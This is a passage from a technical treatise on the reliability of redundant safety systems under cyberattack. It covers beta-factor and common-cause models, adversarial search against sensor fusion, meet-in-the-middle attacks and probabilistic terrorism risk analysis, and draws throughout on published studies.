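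Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring intrusion detectors (programs that watch a network for hostile activity) separately for each category of attack, because attackers control the mix of attacks and can change it. If a pair of detectors misses few attacks on average but many of one kind, the average is a poor guide to how often the pair will miss an attacker who uses only that kind.

An attacker may also be able to use knowledge of one system against another. When Cao and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the fusion algorithm, their objects succeeded more than 90% of the time. Objects optimized against one fusion algorithm succeeded about 75% of the time, on average, against others. In the toy case, by contrast, an attacker who knew only channel A succeeded one time in 1,000. The fusion algorithms evidently shared many weaknesses, so a designer shouldn't assume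 that a partly informed attacker will do much worse than a fully informed one.

Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on the kind of secrecy that hiding the failure regions would require. They follow a principle from cryptography that the attacker knows everything about the defence except, at most, a small secret. They require that nobody can extract the secret by querying the system and that the defender can easily replace it. Unlike a password, which can meet both requirements, a failure region meets neither, because attackers can look for it by querying the channel, and the owner must redesign the channel if the region becomes known.

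Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, rule out secrecy for the motor controller they analyse, because the component documentation reveals much of the design and attackers can buy a unit to study. Unless an owner can show that attackers lack this knowledge, the table's column for an attacker who knows both channels is the appropriate one to plan for, although it leaves out the effort of the search.

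### Altering the channels

Besides choosing inputs from existing failure regions, attackers can alter a channel so that new failure regions appear. *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks* (Popov, 2017) models successful attacks on industrial control software in this way. Popov's *A SAN Model of effect of cyber-attacks on reliability* implements the idea as a simulation in which each successful malicious demand adds a set of failure regions to the compromised software.

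An attacker who can alter a channel can cause joint failure even when the channels' failure regions are disjoint. In the toy case with no shared demands, if the attacker makes B also fail on the 1,000 demands that make A fail, ordinary use causes joint failure once in 1,000 demands, and the attacker can cause it at will.

An attacker who alters a channel doesn't have to choose when the system fails. Gashi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack on a two-out-of-three controller. In a direct attack, the attacker makes a majority of channels agree on an unsafe action. In an indirect attack, the attacker disables a channel, so that the next accidental failure causes the harm. If one of two independent channels, each with a PFD of one in 1,000, has been disabled without anyone noticing, the pair fails a thousand times more often than its designers calculated, and the resulting accident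 may look like bad luck. An indirect attack works only while the disabled channel appears to be working. Gashi and colleagues left indirect attacks out of their analysis, which concerned forged messages on communication lines, because routine checks on message values would probably expose them quickly.

Separate channels can make alteration take more effort. An accident may expose every channel to the same stress at once, but Gashi and colleagues note that effort an attacker puts into channel A is not available for channel B. This helps only if each channel needs its own attack. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which direct computers to web addresses. Physically attacking all 13 would take close to 13 times the effort of attacking one. If a software defect opened a back door in all of them, attacking all 13 would take almost no more effort than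 attacking one. And if corrupting one server could subtly subvert the rest, an attacker would need to compromise only one to compromise them all.

The timing of attacks also matters. Popov compared independent attacks on the two channels of a one-out-of-two system with attacks that an adversary synchronizes, under maintenance policies such as patching and regularly restoring the software to a clean state. Synchronized attacks could make the system more than ten times less reliable than independent ones, probably because maintenance can repair one channel before a separate attack reaches the other, but not when both are compromised at the same time. Popov calls the result unsurprising and uses it to argue that engineers need an adequate model of the adversary before they judge a security measure.

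Evidence about one route therefore doesn't carry over to the other. Carlini and colleagues say that defences against malicious inputs aren't meant to cover flipped bits in a neural network's weights, errors in its data processing or planted back doors. A proof that two failure regions are disjoint applies only to the channels the engineers analysed, and even a legitimate software update can move either region.

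## How much effort does it take to find a shared failure?

An attacker who has copies of both channels still has to find a demand that defeats them together, and the probability s of finding one depends on the attacker's effort. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed measuring deliberate breaches against this effort, much as reliability engineers measure failures against time. Time is a poor scale for breaches because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without one. An engineer would therefore estimate effort to breach instead of time to failure. Effort here includes money, skill, hours of work and practice on a different system.

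These kinds of effort are hard to put on one scale. An attacker can offer a bribe in a moment, and its chance of success depends on the amount. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) reports two experiments on the problems of measuring effort and reward. When the attacker searches on a computer, though, the number of demands tried is a usable measure of effort.

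### Blind search

The simplest search draws demands at random from the operational profile until one defeats both channels. If the shared failure region has probability q, each try misses with probability 1−q, so the chance of at least one success in n tries is

s = 1 − (1−q)ⁿ

A 95% chance of success takes about 3/q tries. Suppose that a simulator can run both channels on 100 demands a second:

| Probability of the shared region (q) | Tries for a 95% chance | One simulator | 1,000 simulators |
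|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 5 minutes | under a second |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 8 hours | 30 seconds |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 11 months | 8 hours |
| 10⁻¹² | 3 trillion | 950 years | 11 months |

If two independent channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, the probability q that both fail on the same demand is 10⁻⁶, and one machine can probably find a shared failure overnight. The developer can run the same search first and fix what it finds. If each channel fails only once in a million demands, q is 10⁻¹² and blind search is slow for everyone. A developer who ran one simulator for a year would have about a 0.3% chance of finding a shared failure.

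An attacker could cut the 950 years considerably, because a random search can be split among machines with no loss of efficiency and needn't follow the operational profile. If the shared region lies entirely within the 1% of demands that are hard for both channels, an attacker who simulates only those needs 9.5 years on one machine, or three and a half days on 1,000. But a simulator that renders a street in detail for both a camera and a LiDAR may run much more slowly than 100 demands a second. For very reliable channels, the main reason to worry about attackers is therefore that they can search in ways that aren't random.

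### Guided search

A blind try shows only whether an input causes the shared failure, and because it almost never does, the attacker learns very little. Many machine-learning channels reveal more. A pedestrian detector typically computes a confidence score and reports a pedestrian when the score passes a threshold. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute the gradient of that score, which shows how much the score would change if each number in the input rose slightly. The attacker then changes each number a little in the direction that lowers the score, recomputes the gradient and repeats. To attack two channels, the attacker can lower a combination of both scores.

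According to Cao and colleagues, such a search typically takes thousands of iterations. Even at one second each, 10,000 iterations would take less than three hours. Their search moved the points that define the virtual traffic cone's surface. They could not drive a car past thousands of versions of the cone, so they simulated what the camera and the LiDAR would record.

Cao and colleagues had to construct the gradient themselves. Common LiDAR software groups the measured points into cells and computes features such as their average height. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so a slight movement of the object changes nothing until a point crosses a boundary, and then the features jump. They replaced this step with a smooth approximation and followed its gradient, so the lack of a ready-made gradient added some engineering work but didn't protect the system.

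Ordinary program code can be harder to search in this way. A program with the 180-degree mistake from Knight and Leveson's experiment may give correct answers on inputs close to those that trigger the mistake, so its output doesn't show an attacker which input to try next. The attacker has to read the code, or guess the mistake as another programmer might.

### Replicas and substitutes

Cao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy or rent the same model of car and reverse-engineer its perception software, which other researchers had shown to be possible with Tesla's Autopilot, or could choose a car that runs open-source software.

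An attacker with a replica can test attacks without the owner seeing them. Operators can investigate suspicious inputs or lock out a user after several failures, but these measures limit only attempts on the real system. If the search takes 10,000 tries on a replica, the owner may see only the successful attack that follows.

An attacker without a replica of the target can search on a substitute and hope that the result transfers, as Cao and colleagues' objects usually did between fusion algorithms. If each design had only a 10% chance of transferring, independently of the others, the attacker would need to try ten designs on average. The independence assumption is doubtful here too, because a target that resists one design may resist the rest for the same reason.

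### How close the nearest failure can be

Guided search can succeed in so few steps partly because an improbable region can lie close to most points when the input has thousands of dimensions. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied a theorem of 1975, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, to image classifiers. Take one correctly classified image and make many noisy copies by adding random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in it. Suppose that the classifier fails on a fraction μ of the copies, with μ below one half. Then at least half of the copies lie within a distance

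d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

of an input on which the classifier fails. Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left, which is negative when μ is below one half. Distance is Euclidean: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The formula is easiest to understand when a flat boundary separates failures from successes. Whether a copy fails then depends only on the noise perpendicular to the boundary, which follows a one-dimensional normal curve. For a fraction μ of the copies to land beyond the boundary, the boundary must be d from the original image. By the theorem, no failure region of another shape with the same probability is further from the typical copy.

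Suppose the noise has a σ of 0.1 and the failure rate is 1%, so that d is 0.23. The small colour images in the CIFAR-10 dataset contain 3,072 numbers each, so a typical noisy copy lies about 5.5 from the original. That is more than 20 times as far as a well-aimed change needs to move the image, yet only 1 in 100 noisy copies causes a failure.

Because the normal curve drops so steeply, extra reliability moves the failures only slightly farther away. When μ falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², blind search takes a million times longer, but the upper limit on d rises only 48%, from 4.75σ to 7.03σ. If the number of steps in a guided search grows roughly in proportion to distance, the upper limit on steps also rises by only about 48%.

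The theorem holds for any failure region, so it can cover a shared one. Treat the camera image and the LiDAR measurements as a single long list of numbers, scaled so that the noise is equally large in each, and let μ be the probability that both channels fail. But the result depends on conditions that a road may not meet:

- μ is the failure rate among noisy copies of one scene. A PFD, which averages over ordinary use, can't stand in for it.
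- The guarantee covers half of those noisy copies. It doesn't cover half of all natural scenes, or even the original image.
- The attacker must be able to change every number in any direction. Somebody who leaves an object on a road can't do that, so the nearest failure may lie outside the reachable set.
- μ must be greater than zero. If the channels' failure regions are disjoint, the formula sets no limit.

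The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the nearby failure, and computing the exact distance to it is very hard in general (NP-hard). Ford and colleagues therefore tested whether a practical search could get close. For each test image, they made 1,000 noisy copies and ran a 200-step gradient search from each. In all five models, the distances they found were close to the theoretical ceiling.

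They also searched from clean images, which the theorem doesn't cover. A model trained on the ImageNet photographs mislabelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one picture as a miniature poodle. The flat-boundary formula predicts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246 from the clean picture, and a directed search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024. The noisy copies were about 31 from the clean picture.

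### What later work has changed

Some related theorems about whole populations of images seemed to make nearby failures inevitable for every classifier. Those theorems assume that the images spread smoothly over the space of possible inputs. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimated, for real image datasets, how robust a classifier could be if it made at least a given share of errors. In most settings, the best trained models were far less robust than this limit allowed. This is compatible with Ford and colleagues' result, which takes a model's errors in noise as given, because a better classifier might make fewer of those errors.

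Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier exists if each class of images occupies its own small region and the regions are well separated. Human vision copes well with small changes to natural images, which they take as a reason to think that real data have some such structure. They also proved a partial converse: if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have most of its probability in a volume that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Proving that a robust classifier exists does not by itself show how to build one.

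The most recent test leaves the cause unsettled. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks, many with defences, on three image collections at several resolutions. The classes occupied such tiny volumes that one of the earlier impossibility theorems gave a meaningless bound, though the volume estimates are rough because the team had to add altered copies of the images to each class. Yet attacks became easier as resolution increased.

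The mean squared change needed to fool one undefended vegetable-seed classifier on 90% of images fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. The larger images have 39 times as many values to change, so the total Euclidean distance doubled, but the change would look fainter. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of neural networks causes this. The safer reading for an engineer is that guided search works well against today's networks, but nobody has shown that it must work against every possible channel.

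### When effort adds instead of multiplying

Suppose a system has two layers of protection, each of which fails against one try in 1,000. If a single try has to defeat both layers and the attacker sees only the final result, success takes an average of 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 tries. If the attacker learns when the first layer fails and can keep it open while working on the second, the average is 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000. A third layer of the same strength raises these averages to a billion and 3,000.

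Two redundant channels can fall into either case. An attacker who uses stickers against the camera and a laser against the LiDAR can develop each attack separately, so the total effort is roughly the sum of the two. With a single object, the attacker has to find one shape that defeats both channels, and a change that hides it from the LiDAR may make it visible to the camera again.

Separate replicas of the channels help a blind search very little. If each channel fails independently once in a million demands, the attacker can test a trillion demands on channel A and pass only the million or so failures to channel B. This saves nearly all the work on B, but the attacker must still run all trillion demands on A. Guided search can avoid multiplying the effort for the two channels because the attacker sees both scores at every step and can correct a change that helps against one channel but hurts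 against the other.

Concealing the channels' individual results makes it harder for an attacker to see their own progress, but only on the system in service. On a replica, the attacker may be able to connect to each channel directly.

Cryptographers met this problem when they tried to strengthen the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key. Encrypting a message twice with two separate keys gives 2¹¹² possible pairs of keys, which suggests that an attacker would need up to 2¹¹² trials. But an attacker who knows one message and its doubly encrypted form can work from both ends:

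1. Encrypt the message with every possible first key, and store the 2⁵⁶ results.
2. Decrypt the final text with every possible second key, and look up each result in the store.
3. Where two results match, test that pair of keys on a second known message.

The correct pair always produces a match, because both halves of the calculation reach the same intermediate text. About 2⁴⁸ wrong pairs also match by chance, and the second message eliminates nearly all of them. The search takes about 2⁵⁶ + 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ steps, so the second encryption only doubles the work. The attacker never confirms either key on its own here, but the stored table lets them search each half separately and combine the results afterwards.

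The saving in time requires a table that, at 16 bytes an entry, would fill about a million one-terabyte drives. Dinur, Dunkelman and colleagues note in *Multiple Results on Multiple Encryption* that time multiplied by memory still comes to 2ⁿ for a combined key of n bits, which is 2¹¹² for double DES. Adding a third operation doesn't necessarily help. *On the security of multiple encryption* analyses a scheme whose third operation reuses the first key. An attacker who can choose the messages breaks it with about 2⁵⁶ operations and as many words of memory. The paper still concludes that both this scheme and double encryption are a significant improvement over single encryption.

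### One search, many copies

A worn valve fails in one plant, but a demand that defeats both channels of one car should defeat every car with the same channels and software, so the attacker has to run the search only once. Spread over a fleet of 100,000 cars, the eight-hour search in the table takes about 0.3 seconds of computing per car. Even the 950-year search, which 1,000 simulators finish in 11 months, takes less than four days of one simulator's time per car.

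An attacker has to repeat some of the work for each use. The object must be placed on each road, and Cao and colleagues assumed that the attacker would first collect camera and LiDAR recordings there. With planted faults, preparation takes an even larger share of the effort. Littlewood and colleagues observed in 1993 that the effort goes into inserting the fault before the system enters service, and that triggering it later is likely to be trivial.

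## Does setting the beta factor to one repair the model?

An engineer who accepts that one search can defeat both channels might stop claiming any benefit from the second. In the beta-factor model, this means setting β to 1, so that every failure of one channel counts as a failure of both. The engineer then doesn't need to estimate how strongly the channels' failures depend on each other, because β = 1 already assumes the strongest possible dependence.

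### The most that two fixed probabilities allow

Whenever both channels fail, channel A fails, so joint failure can't be more probable than the failure of A. The same goes for B, and therefore

P(A and B fail) ≤ min(P(A fails), P(B fails))

This is the upper Fréchet bound, and it holds whatever makes the failures coincide. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B once in 500, A and B can't fail together more than once in 1,000 demands.

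For two equally reliable channels, β = 1 makes the probability of joint failure equal to this bound. In the worked example, with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test, the pair's PFD rises from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.4 × 10⁻³, the same as for a single channel. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that plants rarely need, SIL 3 covers PFDs from 10⁻⁴ up to 10⁻³ and SIL 2 covers those from 10⁻³ up to 10⁻². The pair therefore drops from the SIL 3 band to the SIL 2 band.

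Setting β to 1 is a sound worst case for accidental failures, and a very conservative one, since the checklist in IEC 61508 never gives a β above 10%. A system that meets its target even with β = 1 doesn't rely on redundancy.

### Why the worst case isn't the worst under attack

Setting β to 1 does not repair the model, because it keeps the channel failure probabilities that engineers measured in ordinary use, and an attacker changes them. When an attacker submits a demand that defeats both channels, each channel fails with probability one, and so does the pair. The Fréchet bound still holds, but it limits joint failure only to the smaller of the two channel probabilities, which is now one, so it rules nothing out. In the toy case with identical channels, setting β to 1 gives a joint failure probability of one in 1,000, while an informed attacker succeeds every time.

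Rausand notes that beta can also be read as the probability that a failure is a common-cause failure, given that the channel has failed, so it can't exceed one. He criticises the model for holding the total rate λ constant. When engineers make a channel less vulnerable to shared causes, beta falls, but the calculated rate of independent failures rises to compensate. Conversely, setting β to one reclassifies all of a channel's failures as common-cause failures without adding any to the total.

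Suppose the owner buys better valves, with a tenth of the old λ. Even with β = 1, the PFD falls to 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ and the pair is back in the SIL 3 band. But slower corrosion does not stop an intruder who can command both valves to stay open, so the lower PFD does not reflect any added protection against the attack.

Rausand describes the C-factor model, which defines the common-cause rate as a multiple C of the independent rate. C can exceed one, so an analyst can make the total rate as large as they like. But the common-cause rate is still proportional to a rate of accidental failure, so better valves would still appear to reduce the threat.

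One can work out when β = 1 happens to be safe anyway. Let a be the fraction of demands that are successful attacks, and let the pair have its usual PFD of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ on the others. The overall PFD is then

a + (1−a) × 2.4 × 10⁻⁴

This stays below 4.4 × 10⁻³ only if a is less than about one in 240. A plant that needs its shutdown system once a year could tolerate less than about one successful attack every 240 years. Setting β = 1 implicitly assumes that attacks succeed no more often than this, and whether anyone can support that assumption is a separate problem.

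### Why other values of beta don't carry over either

Beta is a constant in the model, but an attacker's chance of success grows with effort. In the toy case with a beta of 5%, one failure picked from channel A's list defeats both channels 5% of the time. An attacker who tries ten different failures from the list has about a 40% chance of defeating both, and one who tries 59 has a 95% chance. The channels are the same throughout, so the attacker's chance depends on the number of attempts as well as on the design.

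Beta can rise even when the channels' failures are independent. In that case beta, the share of A's failures that B also suffers, equals B's own failure probability. If an attacker raises that probability from 0.1% to 90%, for instance by jamming B, beta rises by the same amount while the failures remain independent.

The IEC 61508 checklist can't supply a better value for beta. Rausand counts about 40 yes-or-no questions, and most of the topics concern accidents. One topic, environmental control, touches on intruders because it includes control of personnel access. A design earns the other points whether or not an attacker can get past the defence. Separate cable routes protect against a fire or a saboteur in one duct, but not against someone on a network that reaches both cabinets. Two sensors earn diversity points if they use different technology, even if one oddly shaped object can fool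 both.

Another mismatch appears when many sites use the same design. Suppose 1,000 plants each have a pair with a PFD of 4.4 × 10⁻³ and each face one demand a year. If accidents at different plants are independent, about four pairs fail per year on average, and more than 15 fail in the same year less than once in 50,000 years. A 0.44% chance each year that one attack defeats all 1,000 pairs gives the same average. Each plant's PFD is identical in the two cases, but an insurer or a national grid operator would not regard them as the same risk.

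Industrial safety engineers usually leave beta unchanged and analyze attacks separately. IEC 61508 calls for a security threat analysis if the hazard analysis identifies malicious action as reasonably foreseeable. In *Systems engineering approach to functional safety and cyber security*, Kosmowski has the analyst verify the SIL with a probabilistic model that includes common-cause failure, then check the result against a separate security assurance level for the part of the plant where the safety function is located. This avoids the mistake of including attacks in a failure rate, but it produces two grades and no combined probability.

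### Attacks that add failure regions

An attack can change the channels' own failure probabilities, and a model can represent that change directly. Popov's 2017 model adds failure regions to a channel when an attack succeeds. Patching and cleansing (the periodic restoration of clean software) remove them.

A made-up case shows why it matters so much whether an attacker strikes the two channels separately or together. Let each clean channel fail on one demand in 1,000, independently of the other. Let a successful attack raise a channel's PFD to one in ten, and suppose that maintenance keeps each channel compromised for only 5% of the time. Each channel then has an average PFD of about 0.6%, however the attacks are timed. The pair's PFD depends heavily on the timing:

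| Attacks on the two channels | PFD of the pair |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 28,000 |
| Synchronised, added failure regions overlap only by chance | 1 in 2,000 |
| Synchronised, same failure region added to both | 1 in 200 |

Both channels are compromised at once 0.25% of the time if attacks are independent and 5% of the time if they are synchronised. Synchronisation makes the pair fail 14 times as often, which is consistent with Popov's factor of more than ten. The increase comes from covariance, as with the difficulty function, except that the two channels share bad periods instead of hard demands.

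Setting β to 1 with the PFD measured before the attacks would predict one joint failure in 1,000 demands. That rate is too high for the first two rows and too low by a factor of five for the third. So the repair can fail even against an attacker who never makes failure certain and is locked out 95% of the time.

Maintenance also helps less against synchronised attacks. If more frequent cleansing halves the time that the channels spend compromised, joint failures fall by about two-thirds when attacks are independent but only by half when they are synchronised.

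### The same idea on a power grid

*Quantitative Evaluation of the Efficacy of Defence-in-Depth in Critical Infrastructures* (Netkachov, Popov and Salako, 2019) applies a simplified version of this model to NORDIC-32, a reference design for a power transmission network with 32 substations. Its protection devices disconnect a line, generator or load when it is overloaded. In the simulation, a failed device disconnects its line or generator when it shouldn't, and the rest of the network has to operate without that line or generator.

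Each channel of a device can be working, failed, compromised, or compromised and failed, so a two-channel device has 16 possible states. The device counts as failed in the four states where neither channel is working. A compromised channel keeps working but fails a thousand times as often as a clean one, which fails about once in ten years.

The attacker picks a substation at random, tries to break one of its firewall's rules, and then attacks the protection devices unless an intrusion detector intervenes first. If the attacker knows that a device has two channels, they compromise both in the same visit; otherwise they compromise only one.

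Netkachov and colleagues simulated ten years of operation 300 times for each arrangement. Without attacks the network delivered 98.45% of its maximum supply. Weekly attacks on all types of device caused these additional losses, in percentage points of that maximum:

| Inspection and cleansing | One channel | Two channels, independent attacks | Two channels, synchronised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
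| None | 19.3 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| Yearly | 6.2 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Monthly | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

Synchronised attacks cost about twice as much power as independent ones without inspections and more than six times as much with yearly inspections. The widening gap is what the made-up case would suggest, since cleansing does more against attacks that arrive separately. (The monthly figure for independent attacks is too close to the simulation's random error to give a meaningful ratio.)

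The last column also shows that β = 1 underestimates the benefit of a second channel. If every failure struck both channels, the second would be useless, but it roughly halved losses at every inspection interval, even against the attacker who compromises both. This is probably because the compromised channels still fail at separate random times, so one may be repaired before the other fails. An attacker who could trigger both failures at a chosen moment would remove that benefit, but the simulation doesn't include one.

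Without attacks, one-channel and two-channel devices performed identically, because devices that fail once in ten years rarely affect the grid. An engineer who considered only accidental failures would conclude that the second channel was not worth its cost.

How far to trust these numbers depends on the thousandfold increase in the failure rate. Netkachov and colleagues chose this factor after finding that a tenfold increase had a negligible effect. They checked it against a detailed simulation of a stealthy attack, in which the intruder lowers the threshold at which devices trip. With weekly attacks and monthly inspections, the detailed version delivered 96.9% of the maximum supply and the simplified one 97.7%, an agreement they call striking. Measured from the 98.45% baseline, though, the simplified version captures only about half of the extra loss. The other cases they ran agree much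 less well. Without inspections, the detailed attack left 22% of the supply and the simplified one 79%. A single factor tuned to one maintenance schedule evidently doesn't transfer to another, and much the same objection applies to a fixed beta.

They also assumed that cleansing always works and that compromising a channel twice is no worse than compromising it once. They accept that the likelihood of attacks may be unknowable and recommend running such models over a range of plausible values. That seems reasonable for comparing designs, because the ranking may hold even when the absolute figures are wrong.

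### Can the dependence itself respond to attacks?

Kosari, Popov and Roy (2023) applied the approach to cars in *Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks*. Their model has a perception system, which detects hazards, and a safety monitor, which is meant to prevent an accident when other components go wrong. The two aren't strictly a redundant pair, but the monitor exists partly to catch perception mistakes. In the model, attacks arrive on average once every ten hours and half of them succeed.

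Without attacks, the probability of an accident within 100 hours was 0.4%. Attacks that made the monitor ten times worse at handling correctly detected hazards raised this to 14%. Each of the other four kinds of damage, such as missing hazards more often or noticing them later, had almost no effect alone. All five together raised the probability above 90%.

Adding up the separate effects would have given about 14%. The combined effect is so much worse because each defence limits the harm when the other fails. Missing a hazard more often does little harm while few missed hazards lead to accidents, but the attacker can remove both protections. Kosari and colleagues point out that safety engineers often analyse one failure at a time, which is defensible for accidents without a common cause but hard to justify for attacks. They took their rates for ordinary road hazards from public datasets but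 assumed the attack rates and the size of the damage, so the 90% illustrates the interaction and is not a prediction about real cars.

Li, Liu and Li's model in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) is probably the closest thing to a beta that responds to attacks. They use copulas, functions that combine separate probabilities into a joint one, with a parameter for the strength of the dependence. The inputs are the chance of a hardware failure, which changes with age, and the chance of a successful cyberattack, with attempts that become more frequent over time according to a power law. They prove that joint failure becomes more likely as the dependence parameter rises and less likely with prompt patching.

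This model can't yet replace beta. Its two events are a hardware failure and an attack, not the failures of two redundant channels, and the analyst chooses the dependence parameter instead of deriving it from what an attacker knows or spends. Every copula also satisfies the Fréchet bound, so setting the dependence to its maximum gives the same upper limit as β = 1, and only the growing chance of a successful attack can raise that limit.

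## Can a deliberate attack be given a probability at all?

Models that combine accidents with attacks need a probability or rate for the attacks. In the last section's example, setting β to 1 was safe only if fewer than about one demand in 240 was a successful attack, and the power-grid simulation assumed a weekly attack. Engineers get accident rates from maintenance records and tests, but they have disputed since the 1970s whether they can get comparable figures for attacks. Security standards mostly avoid the question by rating the attacker or the attack instead.

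### Rasmussen's doubt

Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to break reactor accidents down into chains of failures and give each link a probability. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (Rasmussen, 1976), he considered using PRA for "safeguards", the measures that protect nuclear plants and materials against sabotage and theft. He concluded that the method could help people develop effective safeguards, but that an overall numerical assessment was "at present beyond the capability of the methodology".

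"At present" doesn't rule out better methods later. However, Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, quotes a stronger remark from the same paper, where Rasmussen doubted that these procedures could quantify safeguards risks at all. Wyss explains this by saying that the probability of attack lacks statistical properties such as randomness, which more data wouldn't supply.

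Other safeguards specialists were willing to try estimating the likelihood of an attack. *Societal Risk Approach to Safeguards Design and Evaluation* starts from how often theft or sabotage would occur and how much harm would follow. The aim is to add no significant risk to those the public already faces. A report from Sandia National Laboratories discusses conceptual and technical problems in applying an equation of this kind.

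### A product of three factors

The argument became more pressing after the attacks of September 2001, when the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to divide its budget among many possible targets. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, give the usual formula:

Risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C

P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S | A) is the probability that it succeeds if it happens, and C is the resulting loss. Analysts call these factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. Ezell and colleagues call the product of the three a useful first-order indicator, and agree that P(A) is the hardest factor to estimate.

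Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects that the formula doesn't adjust for correlations between its factors, that analysts can't simply add up the resulting risks, and that the scores don't show how to spend a budget well. The first objection also applies to calculations that assume independence. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time at half of a country's substations and 10% of the time at the other half, and the average substation has a 10% chance of attack each year. Multiplying the averages gives a 5% chance of a successful attack per substation. If attackers target only the weaker half, those substations have a 20% chance of attack and the others have none, so the true average is 9%. The four-point difference is the covariance between threat and vulnerability, similar to the covariance that arises when two programs tend to fail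 on the same demands.

An analyst can avoid this error by applying the formula to each substation separately. But P(A) for one substation then depends on how well its owner has defended it compared with the others, so it changes whenever security improves at any substation.

### Estimates that attackers can react to

Unlike an earthquake, an attack may depend on the forecast. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. The attacker carries out the third, so the two attacks the experts thought most likely have a probability of zero.

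The same ranking can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who has no idea what will work may try whatever the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed. The top-ranked attack then happens, even if the experts ranked the attacks at random. Whether the ranking is right therefore depends on the attacker's decision rule, which the formula omits.

Keeping the analysis secret prevents both effects, but P(S | A) still depends on the attacker's patience. Suppose an attack's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% each day, and the attacker can tell each morning what it is. An attacker who strikes on the first day succeeds 50% of the time on average. One who waits for a day with a chance of at least 90% succeeds 95% of the time, after an average wait of about ten days. The defences are the same in both cases, so a vulnerability figure means little without a statement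 of how long the attacker will wait. An attacker who waits for fog to degrade a car's sensors is using the same strategy.

### An attacker who knows more than the defender

In Brown and Cox's most instructive example, the attacker doesn't need to see any of the defender's analysis. The attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, A or B, and cares only about success. Both sides initially believe that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. A successful attack kills a million people if the target is undefended. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts deaths at either to 200,000.

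On these figures the attacker should choose B, but splitting the defence between A and B can still save more lives than defending only B. Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker carries it out. With probability 0.4 it would not, and the attacker falls back on A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Defending only B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

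The same arithmetic gives the expected deaths for each amount of research:

| What the attacker can find out | No defence | Defend only B | Split the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 720,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work, preferring A if both would | 720,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Defending only B is right if the attacker can't learn anything that would make A the better target. For example, if research can only refine B's chance of success to 0.4 or 0.8 and A's to 0.25 or 0.35, B is always the attacker's better choice. So the defender has to estimate what the attacker will be able to learn, which is a separate question from how likely each attack is to work.

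When the defender can't answer that question, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means listing the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, finding the worst expected loss for each plan, and choosing the plan whose worst loss is smallest. Here that plan is to split the defence, which has a worst case of 144,000 expected deaths, compared with 342,000 without splitting. But if the attacker knows nothing, splitting doubles expected deaths from 60,000 to 120,000.

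When the attacker can research both targets, the probability of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, because the attacker gives up if neither attack would work. But every attack then succeeds, compared with 60% without research, so the undefended death toll is higher, as the table shows. Brown and Cox also claim that the defender's risk is lowest in this case, which is true of the probability of an attack but not of the death toll. An attacker who tests designs on a replica of a car is similarly well informed, so estimating P(S | A) from past attempts by less careful people would give a misleadingly low figure.

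Past records can even point to the wrong target. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, type A attacks have succeeded about four times as often as type B, but only because skilled attackers have mostly chosen type A:

| Past successes | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

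A defender who sees only the last row will strengthen defences against type A. If that pushes attackers towards type B, both groups will succeed about twice as often as before.

### Choices treated as chance events

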